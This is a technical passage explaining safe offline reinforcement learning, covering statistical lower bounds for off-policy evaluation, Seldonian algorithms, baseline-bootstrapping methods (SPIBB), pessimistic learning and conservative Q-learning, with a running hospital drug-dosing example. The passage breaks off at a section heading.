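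Here t is about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and a large sample. This bound is 0.807 with 1,000 patients and 0.822 with 2,000, so the candidate passes with far fewer records. The formula assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution. The central limit theorem makes this nearly true for a large enough sample, but the hospital can't use the theorem to check whether its own sample is large enough. The t bound therefore holds only approximately, and its real error rate could exceed 5 per cent.

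| Bound | 1,000 patients | 2,000 patients | 10,000 patients | Patients needed to reach 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.744 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 8,430 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.747 | 0.785 | 0.830 | 6,020 |
| Student's t (approximate) | 0.807 | 0.822 | 0.843 | 1,760 |

All three formulas assume the importance weights are correct. If the doctors had unrecorded reasons for their choices, the estimate can be wrong by more than any of these margins, no matter how many patients there are.

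### Why long trajectories needed a new bound

The running example has a maximum weight of 3 because each patient needs only one decision. If each patient needed ten, with the same probabilities each time, a patient who got the high dose every time would have a weight of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, though only about one patient in 10 million would have this record. The hospital would need more than three trillion patients to reduce Hoeffding's margin to 0.04. The empirical Bernstein bound would require far fewer patients, but its range term alone would still require about 13 million.

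Weighted returns of this kind have a *heavy upper tail*, meaning that most are close to zero and a few are enormous. Thomas and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test in which a program has to drive an underpowered car up a hill. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest they saw in 100,000 trajectories was about 316. Bounds that depend on the largest possible value therefore allow for events that almost never happen.

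Their solution is to cut off the tail. They choose a threshold c and replace any weighted return above c with c itself. This can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the new mean is also a lower bound on the candidate's value. They then apply the empirical Bernstein formula to the clipped returns, with c in place of b:

lower bound = (average clipped return) − s_c × √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c × ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

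Here s_c is the standard deviation of the clipped returns. A low threshold c removes too much of the candidate's real value from the estimate, while a high one loosens the bound because the clipped returns can again span a wide range. The best threshold for the mountain car data was around 100. The threshold must not depend on the data used to compute the bound, so the method uses a twentieth of the trajectories to choose c and the rest to compute the bound.

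The average weighted return in the mountain car test was 0.191, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new method gave a 95 per cent lower bound of 0.154. The empirical Bernstein bound was −129,703 and Hoeffding's was −5,831,000. Both are valid but useless, since the value can't be negative. Anderson's inequality, an older method, gave 0.055. It depends on the largest observed value instead of the largest possible one, but it requires all the trajectories to come from a single behaviour policy, whereas the new bound can combine trajectories from several.

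Thomas and colleagues then tested the bound on advertising, using a simulator Adobe had built from a large company's website records. A policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per visitor and earned a reward of 1 for each click. The current policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the candidate 0.086. With 2 million trajectories from the current policy, the lower bound for the candidate was 0.077, just above the current policy's average. The researchers thought such a small guaranteed gain might not justify the cost of switching, so they generated another 3 million trajectories, which raised the bound to 0.0803. They ran the candidate in the simulator only after getting this result. Adding 1 million of its trajectories raised the bound to 0.081. By comparison, Hoeffding's inequality never gave a lower bound above −22.

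The website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so it could collect 2 million records fairly quickly. No hospital could do the same for a single treatment decision. But larger improvements take much less data to detect, and the dosing rule in the running example would save 40 lives per 1,000. On the website, clicks are rare and the candidate's advantage was less than 0.01 clicks per visitor.

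The same formula can also give the confidence that the candidate reaches a level of performance the user chooses. A company can then see the risk of a small loss and the chance of a large gain, instead of a single pass or fail. In another advertising test, with 100,000 trajectories, Thomas found a 95 per cent lower bound of 0.00447 on the candidate's click rate, above the current policy's rate of 0.00432. The candidate's true rate was 0.00496, so the bound certified only about a quarter of the real improvement.

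### Searching for a policy and testing it once

A bound shows whether one given candidate is good enough, but the hospital still has to find that candidate. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, combine the search and the bound in one algorithm:

1. **Split the data.** Put a fifth of the trajectories in a search set and the rest in a test set.
2. **Search for a candidate.** For each policy under consideration, use the search set to predict the lower bound that the test set would give. If the prediction reaches the baseline, score the policy by its estimated value, using weighted importance sampling. Otherwise, score it by the predicted bound. Choose the policy with the highest score.
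3. **Test it once.** Compute the lower bound for this one candidate from the test set. This is the *safety test*.
4. **Deploy or refuse.** If the bound reaches the baseline, return the candidate. If not, return "No Solution Found" and keep the current policy.

Splitting the data keeps the error rate at or below δ however many policies the search considers, because the algorithm tests only one of them on the test set. If it tested two bad policies on the same data and returned either one that passed, its error rate could be as high as 2δ, and a real search may consider thousands.

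Splitting the data leaves less of it for the test, however. A hospital with 10,000 patients would have 8,000 left. In the running example, Hoeffding's bound would fall from 0.823 to 0.819, and the hospital would reject a candidate it would have accepted using all its records. The t bound would still be 0.841.

When the search set is small, the search tends to pick a policy that got lucky on those few trajectories and then fails the test. One remedy is to consider only mixtures of a new policy with the current one:

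mixed policy = α × new policy + (1 − α) × current policy

If doctors give the high dose with probability 0.2 and α is 0.5, the mixed policy can give it with any probability from 0.1 to 0.6. A small α keeps the search close to current practice, where weights are moderate, but limits how much the policy can improve. The algorithm chooses α by repeatedly holding back part of the search set and testing the resulting policies on that part.

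The safety test can use the clipped bound, the t bound or the *bootstrap*. The bootstrap draws 2,000 new samples from the observed returns, with replacement, and averages each one. The spread of these averages shows how much the estimate might vary by chance, and the lower bound is roughly their fifth percentile, with a correction for skewed data. Like the t bound, this bound is approximate. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* calls an algorithm "semi-safe" if it would be safe except that it relies on a false but reasonable assumption, like those behind the t bound and the bootstrap.

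To see how much these approximations matter, the paper computed 95 per cent lower bounds for an artificial heavy-tailed distribution with a known mean, using between 20 and 2,000 samples. In 100,000 trials, the clipped bound never exceeded the true mean, so it was far more cautious than necessary. The t bound was also too cautious in small samples, but its error rate approached 5 per cent as the samples grew. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5 per cent throughout, although it went slightly over when Thomas repeated the experiment with a million trials.

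The t bound is cautious here because small samples usually miss the rare large values, as with importance sampling. In an extreme example Thomas gives from the grid task, one path had a probability of about 0.5 under the new policy and about 10⁻⁴⁷ under the policy that collected the data. More than half of the new policy's value depended on that path, which never appeared in the data. Importance sampling therefore badly underestimated the new policy's value, even with millions of trajectories.

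The paper reports tests of the algorithm on a small grid, on mountain car and on advertising data from another large company, all with δ = 0.05. In mountain car, a single run with the clipped bound found an improvement using 900 trajectories, or 400 when the search was limited to mixtures with the current policy. With 5,000 trajectories, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

A repeated version of the algorithm, called Daedalus, uses each policy that passes to produce the records for the next search. With the bootstrap, it guaranteed improvements from as few as 50 trajectories. After 200 mountain car trajectories, its policies had average returns between 0.7 and 0.86 with the approximate bounds, compared with about 0.6 for a single run. Daedalus does better because it collects data from increasingly good policies, which makes still better ones easier to evaluate.

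The error rates were well below the limit. Daedalus never accepted a worse policy in the grid or advertising tests, and accepted one less than 0.6 per cent of the time in mountain car. The advertising result is weak evidence by itself because it comes from only ten trials. An algorithm with a true error rate of 26 per cent would have about a one in twenty chance of making no errors in ten independent trials.

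The version of Daedalus in these experiments also reuses old test data in later rounds. Those data have already influenced the choice of later policies, so the strict guarantee covers only the first change of policy. Even with fresh test data, the 5 per cent limit applies to each round separately, and the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of rounds.

### The cost of refusing

The most common complaint about these methods is that they block deployment too often. According to *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), the exact bound needs so much data that it is impractical where data are scarce, as in robotics. In the running example, each time a method blocks deployment, the hospital forgoes the 40 extra survivors per 1,000 patients.

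The figures in the table above understate the problem, because they assume that the estimate equals the true value of 0.86. In practice the estimate would be too low about half the time, so with 1,760 patients the t bound would reject this good candidate in about half of all possible datasets. With 1,000 patients, the candidate would pass about one time in three. The hospital would need about 4,000 patients to give it an 80 per cent chance of passing.

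A better estimator can reduce the amount of data needed. If the hospital used weighted importance sampling with an approximate normal bound, about 340 patients would be enough for a lower bound of 0.82, instead of 1,760, again assuming an estimate of 0.86. However, the weighted estimator divides by the sum of all the weights, so the patients' contributions are no longer independent and the exact inequalities don't apply. The estimator is also biased towards current practice, and Thomas warns that when the candidate is worse than current practice, the result may really be a lower bound on the value of current practice. This does little harm if the candidate has to beat current practice to pass, but if the hospital would accept something slightly worse, for example because the new treatment is cheaper, a much worse candidate could pass.

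Another option is to compute the bound with a learned model. In *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022) trained and tested policies on mountain car data in ten rounds, each with 300 new trajectories, 20 for training and 280 for testing. Two of the three training methods produced policies better than the one that had collected the data, but a bootstrap bound from weighted importance sampling never detected this. Bounds from a learned model and from a weighted doubly robust estimator did, by the fourth round for one of the training methods.

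This doesn't mean a hospital should simply switch to a model. A bootstrap measures how much an estimate varies from sample to sample. If the model can't represent how patients respond, the estimate from every sample will have much the same error, and the bound may be narrow but wrong. The mountain car test, where the researchers could run each policy to check its true value, can't show how large this error would be for hospital records.

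Each way of refusing less often therefore depends on an extra assumption. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* argues that this can be a reasonable trade, because even the exact bound assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, and assuming that an average is normally distributed may introduce less error than that. The paper also notes that bootstrap intervals are common in medical research. The argument seems right for a hospital with thousands of patients and one or two decisions per patient. It is less convincing for long trajectories, where a few very large weights can determine the whole estimate.

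### Constraining harm separately from performance

So far, the algorithm guards only against a lower average return. A hospital may care more about a particular harm. It could subtract a penalty for that harm from the reward, but it would have to choose the penalty's size, and with limited data the algorithm might still choose a policy that increases the harm.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, keep the two apart. They call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction, if it meets one or more constraints of the form

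Pr(g(A(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here A(D) is again the policy that the algorithm returns from the data, and g measures undesirable behaviour, with any value above zero being unacceptable. Among the policies it believes to be acceptable, the algorithm looks for the one with the highest return. For decisions such as drug dosing, the researchers define g as

g(π) = (average harm under π) − (average harm under the current policy)

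The user supplies a score for harm in each recorded trajectory, such as 1 if the patient had a dangerous reaction and 0 otherwise. The algorithm has to identify from the data which policies cause such reactions, so the user doesn't need to know this. Thomas says in a UMass Amherst announcement that the motive is that when someone applies a learning algorithm, "it's hard to control its behavior". The new framework moves the difficult statistical work from the user to the algorithm's designer.

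High Confidence Policy Improvement is a special case in which the only harm is a lower return. A user can set several constraints, each with its own error rate, and the approach works for predictions as well as policies. Thomas and colleagues used it to predict the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference in average error between the sexes within 0.05 grade points, with approximately 95 per cent probability. Related work bounds features of the return other than its average. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021), for instance, bounds its variance.

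An algorithm that relies on an approximate bound, such as Student's t, is *quasi-Seldonian*. The researchers used one of these in their best-known example, which adjusts insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. Before each meal, the person injects

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + (carbohydrate in the meal) / CR

CF and CR are settings that a doctor has to estimate for each patient. If the estimates make the dose too large, blood sugar can fall low enough to cause confusion, coma or death. If they make it too small, blood sugar stays high, which does damage over the long term.

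The experiment used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical testing. A hypothetical doctor specified a range for each of two settings, and the current policy drew both settings at random from them every day. The algorithm considered 27 narrower ranges. The reward penalised any departure from the target, and counted low blood sugar twice as heavily as high. The constraint, at δ = 0.05, was that low blood sugar must not increase.

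With only 27 candidates, the algorithm could test every one on all the records instead of splitting the data. It computed 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the current policy, each at a stricter error rate of δ/28, or about 0.0018. The chance that at least one bound fails is then at most about 5 per cent, so the guarantee holds whichever candidate the algorithm chooses.

The algorithm doesn't treat the baseline as known, so it uses an upper bound for the current policy, which makes the test harder to pass. In the running example, a hospital that also had to estimate its baseline of 0.82 and divided δ equally between the two bounds would need about 4,700 patients with the t bound instead of 1,760.

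Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials comparing the quasi-Seldonian algorithm with a simpler one that chose the candidate with the highest estimated reward. With little data, the simpler algorithm often chose settings that increased low blood sugar, even though its reward penalised this. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never chose such settings, and it found an acceptable change sometimes with one month of data and always with five. It began to return changes frequently at around 75 days, about when the simpler algorithm's error rate fell to 5 per cent, so the guarantee caused little extra delay in this experiment.

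In these trials, the new settings reduced low blood sugar but increased high blood sugar, which no constraint prohibited. When the researchers required that time with high blood sugar not increase, the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in all 32 trials. This was the right answer, because each of the 27 candidates would either have broken the constraint or reduced the expected reward. The researchers acknowledge that the framework can't prevent harms that the user never thought of.

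The insulin example partly avoids the earlier problem with averages, where a policy helps most patients and harms others. Each trajectory is one day in the same person's life, so the guarantee is about that person's average day. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten simulated adults and four constraints, and the error rate was always well below 5 per cent.

The conditions were also favourable in other ways. The current policy chose its settings at random from known ranges, so the weights were exact and no hidden factors influenced the doses. A real patient who always used the same CF and CR would provide no evidence about other settings. The algorithm also used a second, slightly different simulated patient to reduce the variance of its estimates. Without it, the algorithm made more errors, but the error rate stayed below 5 per cent. Thomas and colleagues call the experiment a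 proof of principle and say that nobody should use the algorithm as it stands to treat patients. Stanford News (2019) also reported that the group wasn't ready to test it on real people.

### What a few false records can do

The guarantees assume that the records are accurate. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) consider what happens when some are false. They imagine an attacker who wants a bad policy to pass the safety test and can add k invented trajectories to the data. An algorithm that can withstand the worst k additions can also withstand k accidental ones, such as a record that lists the wrong drug because someone misread a handwritten note.

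The best attack is to invent a trajectory with the largest possible weight and the largest possible return. For ordinary importance sampling with Hoeffding's inequality, Ozisik and Thomas show that this raises the lower bound by at most

w_max × [√(ln(1/δ) / 2n) − √(ln(1/δ) / 2(n + k)) + k / (n + k)]

where w_max is the largest possible weight. In the running example, the most damaging false record is a patient who got the high dose and survived. Adding one to 1,000 real patients raises the bound by at most 0.003, and adding ten raises it by at most 0.03. This could change a close decision, but it wouldn't make a terrible policy look good.

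Longer trajectories are much more vulnerable, especially with weighted importance sampling. In the version of the example with ten decisions per patient, a bad candidate might have a weighted estimate of 0.70 from 1,000 real patients whose weights add up to 1,000. If someone adds one false record of a patient who got the high dose all ten times and survived, that record has a weight of 59,049, and the new estimate is (700 + 59,049) / (1,000 + 59,049) = 0.995. Subtracting Hoeffding's margin of 0.039 still leaves a bound of 0.956, so the candidate easily passes.

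The hospital can't simply delete such records, because a genuine record would look the same and be very informative about the candidate. Checking the most heavily weighted charts by hand would help, since there are usually only a few. Medical oversight would still be necessary. The NeurIPS meta-review of the paper (2020) suggested telling readers that a mathematical guarantee on an algorithm does not replace the safety requirements of a particular field, such as diabetes treatment.

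Ozisik and Thomas propose limiting the weights. The user states how many false records there might be and how much those records may raise the bound, and a formula gives the largest weight to allow. The method reduces any larger weight to this limit and requires the candidate to beat the baseline by the permitted increase. This restores the guarantee for ordinary importance sampling if there are no more false records than the user assumed.

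However, this kind of protection leads to more refusals. In the ten-decision example with 1,000 patients, suppose the hospital allows for one false record and an increase of 0.01. The formula then limits weights to about 9.8. Most treatment sequences the candidate would produce have larger weights, so the limit removes much of the candidate's estimated value. Even if every patient survived under the candidate, its estimate would average only 0.43, and the hospital would almost certainly reject it.

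## The case for departing from current practice only where data are plentiful

A final safety test accepts or rejects a candidate policy as a whole. But a hospital may have thousands of records about one decision and only a handful about another, and a candidate that is wrong about the rare decision can fail the test even if it is right about the common one. Romain Laroche, Finale Doshi-Velez and other researchers therefore address safety during learning, with algorithms that depart from current practice only where the evidence is strong.

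A learner that always picks the treatment with the highest estimate, even where data are scarce, tends to pick treatments that did well by chance. The problem is worst in small groups. If a drug has a true survival rate of 0.80 and only five patients of a certain kind receive it, the chance that all five survive is about one in three.

### Copying current practice where counts are low

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed a simple rule, which they call SPIBB. "Baseline" in the name means the behaviour policy itself, and "bootstrapping" means falling back on it, which has nothing to do with the resampling bootstrap of the previous section. The algorithm works like this:

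1. Count how often each action appears in each state, written n(s, a).
2. Mark every state-action pair with a count below a threshold N_min as uncertain.
3. Build an estimated Markov decision process from the records, using the average reward for each pair and the observed frequency of each next state.
4. Find the policy with the highest value in this estimated process, subject to the constraint that π(a|s) = πb(a|s) for every uncertain pair.

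To find the constrained optimum within one state, the algorithm copies the doctors' probability for each uncertain action and gives the remaining probability to whichever other action has the highest estimated value. An action's value depends on later decisions, so the algorithm alternates between estimating values and updating the policy until the policy stops changing.

Suppose doctors choose between three drugs for one kind of patient, and the hospital has 1,000 records and sets the threshold at 100.

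| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' probability | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Patients | 700 | 250 | 50 |
| Estimated survival | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Greedy learner's policy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SPIBB's policy | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A greedy learner gives everyone drug C based on data from only 50 patients. SPIBB keeps the probability of prescribing drug C at its current 0.05 and assigns the other 0.95 to drug B. The estimated survival rate rises from 0.8175 to 0.8455, or 28 more survivors per 1,000 patients. If drug C really is the best, the hospital misses most of its benefit.

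The threshold ensures fairly precise estimates, but SPIBB doesn't test whether drug B is significantly better than drug A. With these counts, a one-sided test of 0.84 against 0.80 gives p = 0.07. SPIBB would make the same change if the estimates were 0.801 and 0.800.

Laroche and colleagues also tried a looser variant that can reduce the probability of an uncertain action but not increase it. If drug C had looked worse than the others, this variant would have stopped using it. The variant has no proven guarantee, but it usually did better in their experiments.

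### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee for the original version is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is at least V(πb) − ζ, where

ζ = [4V_max / (1−γ)] × √[(2 / N_min) × ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)] − [V̂(π) − V̂(πb)]

The first part bounds the loss that errors in the estimated process can cause. V_max is the largest possible return, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The factor 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of decisions that matter, which is 20 at γ = 0.95. The term 2^|S| appears because the proof bounds the error in a whole distribution over next states, and the estimated probability could be wrong for any of the 2^|S| sets of states. The last bracket is the improvement as calculated in the estimated process, which offsets some of the possible loss.

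SPIBB improves on earlier theory by requiring at least N_min samples only for the state-action pairs where it can change the policy. An older theorem required a large count for every pair, but in practice some pairs always have a count near zero.

But the constants are very large. In the three-drug example, with one decision, V_max = 1 and δ = 0.05, the first part is 1.32 and the estimated improvement is 0.028. The theorem therefore allows survival to fall by up to 1.30, which is more than the largest possible fall of 0.82. To rule out any loss, the hospital would need about 224,000 records each for drugs A and B. At the rate doctors prescribe drug B, that would take almost 900,000 patients.

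Laroche and colleagues treat N_min as a setting to tune, and the values they used in experiments were far below what the theorem requires. In their small grid task, with 25 states, four actions and γ = 0.95, a threshold of 20 and δ = 0.1 make the first part of the bound about 126, while returns range only from 0 to 1. The evidence that SPIBB is safe at such thresholds is therefore experimental.

### How SPIBB performed in tests

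In the grid task, a program must reach the opposite corner, and each move goes in the intended direction only 75 per cent of the time. The behaviour policy had a value of 0.4 and the best possible policy had a value of 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets of each size, starting at 10 trajectories, trained a policy on each dataset, and measured the average result and the average of the worst 1 per cent of results.

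Ordinary batch learning improved on the behaviour policy on average, but its worst runs were catastrophic, sometimes even with very large datasets. The behaviour policy took some actions so rarely that even a large dataset contained only one or two examples of them. SPIBB's worst runs stayed at or above the behaviour policy's value, except when the threshold was low and the dataset had only 10 trajectories.

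High Confidence Policy Improvement, the algorithm with a final safety test, was nearly safe but improved less. It performed best at δ = 0.9, a confidence level of 10 per cent, so the experiment hardly tested the method as its designers intended it. The safety tests for two other methods rejected every policy, so the researchers reported those methods' results without the tests.

The researchers then generated random decision problems with behaviour policies of varying quality. When the behaviour policy was poor, ordinary learning was better and safer than SPIBB, which was too cautious with small datasets. When the behaviour policy was close to optimal, only SPIBB avoided serious losses in the worst 1 per cent of runs. A hospital is probably closer to the second case, since its doctors are already fairly good and there are many ways to do worse.

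SPIBB also needs data collected with the policy it falls back on. When the researchers collected the grid data with random moves instead, SPIBB was no longer completely safe at thresholds of 10 or less with 20 or fewer trajectories.

### A softer limit

A count of 99 and a count of 101 are nearly the same evidence, but SPIBB treats them completely differently. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with an error budget ε for each state:

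Σ e(s, a) × |π(a|s) − πb(a|s)| ≤ ε

The sum runs over the actions. The error e(s, a) is inversely proportional to the square root of the count n, so changing the probability of a rare action uses more of the budget. One formula for the error is e = √[(2/n) × ln(2|S||A|/δ)], which gives 0.117 for drug A, 0.196 for drug B and 0.438 for drug C. Moving probability from A to C uses 0.555 of the budget per unit and adds 0.15 to estimated survival, while moving it from A to B uses 0.313 and adds only 0.04. With a budget of 0.1, the best Soft-SPIBB policy therefore raises the probability of drug C from 0.05, where SPIBB would keep it, to 0.23 and lowers that of drug A to 0.52.

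The loss is at most εV_max/(1−γ), or 0.1 here, if the new policy looks at least as good as the behaviour policy in every state, with each action judged by its estimated value when the doctors make all later decisions. For policies that plan several changes in sequence, the proof also assumes that uncertainty doesn't grow too quickly from one decision to the next. A common drug that leads to a rare complication could violate this assumption. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, report that this assumption rarely holds.

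### When nobody has written down the current policy

SPIBB needs to know the doctors' probabilities in order to copy them, and hospitals seldom have these. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, used the observed frequencies instead. If 50 of 1,000 similar patients got drug C, its estimated probability is 0.05. They proved that this adds at most

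[2R_max / (1−γ)] × √[(3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / 2N]

to the possible loss, where R_max is the largest reward at one step, N is the number of trajectories and δ′ controls the extra risk of error, which adds 2δ′ to δ. No choice of threshold can reduce this term. For the small grid with 10,000 trajectories and δ′ = 0.05, it is about 5, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

The experiments were more encouraging. Simão and colleagues used a simulated helicopter that must land near a target, and trained each method on 1,000 datasets of each size. The behaviour policy's average score was 2.27. The table gives the share of trained policies that beat this average, followed by their own average score. The estimated versions used a neural network to predict the behaviour policy's actions. The reward-penalty method subtracts from each reward a penalty that grows as the count falls. Double DQN is a standard deep-learning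 method with no safeguard.

| Method | 3,000 recorded steps | 10,000 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, true behaviour policy | 92.8%; 2.85 | 99.2%; 3.34 |
| SPIBB, estimated behaviour policy | 58.2%; 2.29 | 97.3%; 2.97 |
| Soft-SPIBB, true behaviour policy | 99.0%; 2.99 | 100.0%; 3.54 |
| Soft-SPIBB, estimated behaviour policy | 76.0%; 2.48 | 99.6%; 3.30 |
| Reward penalty | 0.6%; 0.37 | 87.6%; 3.16 |
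| Double DQN | 0.1%; −0.77 | 7.6%; 0.25 |

SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB beat current practice more often than the alternatives did, even with an estimated behaviour policy, but their average scores were not always higher. With 10,000 steps of data, the reward-penalty method averaged 3.16, against 2.97 for SPIBB with an estimated behaviour policy. Estimating the behaviour policy did the most harm when data were scarce, as they are when a hospital studies an uncommon condition. With 3,000 steps, 42 per cent of SPIBB's policies failed to beat current practice.

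Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) explain in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* that SPIBB imitates the doctors where records are rare, which is also where the estimate of what doctors do is least reliable. In their small test problems, SPIBB with an estimated behaviour policy sometimes became less likely to find the best policy as the dataset grew, because rare events had begun to appear but not often enough to estimate well.

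### Several goals and tighter bounds

A single reward can hide a trade-off between survival and side effects. In 2021 Satija and colleagues published *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, which accepts several rewards. The user weights each one, and the algorithm looks for a policy that, with high probability, improves the weighted total without making any individual reward worse than under the behaviour policy. The method combines SPIBB with the separate constraints on harm that Thomas and colleagues proposed. One of its tests used records of sepsis treatment.

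Wienhöft and colleagues worked on the constants. The term 2^|S| comes from treating each transition as a draw from a distribution over every possible state. They split the draw into a chain of yes-or-no questions: did the patient move to state 1, and if not, to state 2, and so on. Each question has only two answers, so its error is easier to bound. The chain exists only in the proof, and the algorithm itself doesn't change. The logarithm in the theorem becomes

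ln(8|S|²|A|² / δ)

The required count now grows logarithmically with the number of states instead of linearly. For 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, V_max = 1, δ = 0.1 and a tolerated loss of 0.1, the old formula requires about 100 million records of each state-action pair and the new one about 21 million. A second method reduces this further by calculating the uncertainty of each yes-or-no question more exactly, but Wienhöft and colleagues say it still requires over 10 million, which is infeasible in practice.

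They therefore tested the improvement indirectly. They chose a threshold for SPIBB by hand, calculated the loss that the old theorem allows, and found the smaller threshold that gives the same loss under the new theorem. In the grid task, SPIBB with the smallest of these thresholds began to improve on the behaviour policy with about half as much data. The new theory lets SPIBB be less cautious for the same nominal guarantee, but that guarantee is still too weak to offer any protection.

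Two papers from 2025 address the data requirement. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* uses known structure in the environment, and *Deep SPI* uses learned models of the environment.

### Handing the decision back to the doctor

A hospital can let its doctors decide instead of training a model to imitate them. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* uses this to avoid estimating the behaviour policy during training. The algorithm recommends an action only if at least N_min similar patients received it and their average return was at least as high as the average for all patients in that state. A state with at least one such action is a *decision point*. In every other state, the algorithm returns "DEFER" and the doctor chooses.

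In the three-drug example, the average for all patients is 0.8175. Drug A has enough records but falls below the average, and drug C is above the average but has too few records. Only drug B meets both conditions, so the algorithm recommends it for everyone. This policy has an estimated value of 0.84, slightly below SPIBB's 0.8455, because it no longer gives drug C to 5 per cent of patients.

The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

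[V_max / (1−γ)] × √[(1 / N_min) × ln(C / δ)]

where C is the number of state-action pairs with at least N_min records. Pairs that hardly ever occur don't loosen this bound, whereas SPIBB's bound depends on every state and action that could exist. With C = 2, the possible loss in the example is 0.19, compared with 1.30 for SPIBB. But the formula can never give a negative loss, so it can't certify an improvement.

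In a test on intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, using a threshold of 50, only this method had a higher estimated value than the doctors, and it deferred to them more than 95 per cent of the time. A clinician could review the few changes it proposed, which would be impossible with a policy that makes a recommendation for every patient at every hour. However, the higher value is still an off-policy estimate, and the version for continuous measurements considers only one change at a time, assuming that doctors make all later decisions.

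### Pessimistic learning

Instead of setting a threshold, a learner can value every action by a deliberately low estimate, which falls further as the supporting data thin out. This is *pessimism*. The standard form, *lower-confidence-bound value iteration*, starts at the last decision and works backwards:

1. For each state and action, estimate the average reward plus the value of whatever state comes next.
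2. Subtract a penalty Γ(s, a), chosen so that the estimate before the penalty is within Γ of the truth with high probability.
3. Choose the action with the highest penalised value, and use that value when evaluating the previous decision.

Jin, Yang and Wang proved the best-known result about this method in 2021, in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* With high probability, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

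V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2 × Σ E_π*[Γ(s_t, a_t)]

where π* is the best possible policy, the sum runs over the decisions, and the expectation is over the states and actions that π* would lead to. Only the uncertainty along the best policy's own path matters. The records can be useless about bad treatments as long as they cover good ones.

The proof for a single decision is short. The chosen action's true value is at least its penalised estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the best action's, or the learner would have chosen the best action instead. The best action's penalised estimate is at most 2Γ below its true value, because the estimate may be too low by up to Γ before the learner subtracts another Γ.

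For the three drugs, Hoeffding's inequality with a total error rate of 0.05 gives penalties of 0.058, 0.098 and 0.219. The penalised values are 0.7415 for drug A, 0.7421 for drug B and 0.7312 for drug C, so the learner chooses drug B by a margin of 0.0006. This choice depends almost entirely on the constant c in the penalty c/√n, which comes from the proof. Any c below 1.41 leads to drug C, and any c above 1.57 leads to drug A.

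Laroche and colleagues found the same sensitivity in practice. In their grid task, the theoretical penalty for the reward-penalty method was 100/√n, but the method worked well at 0.003/√n. At 0.002/√n it behaved much like ordinary learning, and at 0.004/√n it avoided the goal because the records contained too few visits to states near it.

Penalties can also add up against a good action. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* gives an example in which a well-tested action leads to many different states, each rare but nearly all good. The records show clearly that the action works, but a pessimistic learner rejects it because each rare state incurs a penalty.

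Liu and colleagues use a stricter form of pessimism. They estimate how common each state-action pair is in the records and assign a value of zero to any pair below a cutoff, which is the worst possible value if rewards can't be negative. The resulting policy is competitive with the best policy that mostly stays within the well-covered pairs. They point out that checking only whether an action is common in a given state, as several earlier methods did, is not enough, because the state itself may be too rare for any estimate about it to be reliable.

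### Conservative Q-learning

Counting doesn't work well when states are long lists of measurements, because no two patients are identical. Kumar and colleagues proposed *conservative Q-learning*, or CQL, in 2020 as a form of pessimism that needs no counts. It fits a Q-function by minimising

α × {average over s of [ln Σ exp Q(s, a)] − average over (s, a) of Q(s, a)} + ½ × average of [Q(s, a) − y]²

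The averages run over the records, and the sum inside the logarithm runs over all possible actions. The last term is the usual regression on the targets y, as in fitted Q-evaluation. The logarithm is close to the highest Q-value in the state, so the part in braces lowers the Q-values of whichever actions look best and raises those of the actions that doctors took. The setting α controls the strength of this effect.

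For a single decision, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(a) = (average recorded outcome of a) − α × [p(a) / πb(a) − 1]

where p(a) is exp Q(a) divided by the sum of exp Q over all actions. The table shows the solution for the three drugs.

| α | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.840 | 0.950 | C |
| 0.01 | 0.805 | 0.837 | 0.890 | C |
| 0.03 | 0.816 | 0.829 | 0.785 | B |
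| 0.1 | 0.846 | 0.797 | 0.513 | A |

CQL's penalty depends on the doctors' probabilities, not on the number of patients. If the hospital had 50,000 records of drug C out of a million, with the same averages, the table would be identical, even though the evidence for drug C would be overwhelming. The analyst would have to reduce α by hand to weaken the penalty.

The last row also shows that CQL can overestimate an action's value. Its estimate for drug A is 0.846, although the survival rate among patients given that drug was only 0.80. Kumar and colleagues proved that, for a large enough α, CQL gives a lower bound on a policy's value, but the bound applies to an average over the actions of the policy that the penalty targets, not to each action separately. Someone who switched to always giving drug A would be relying on an overestimate.

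### Why pessimism does not settle deployment

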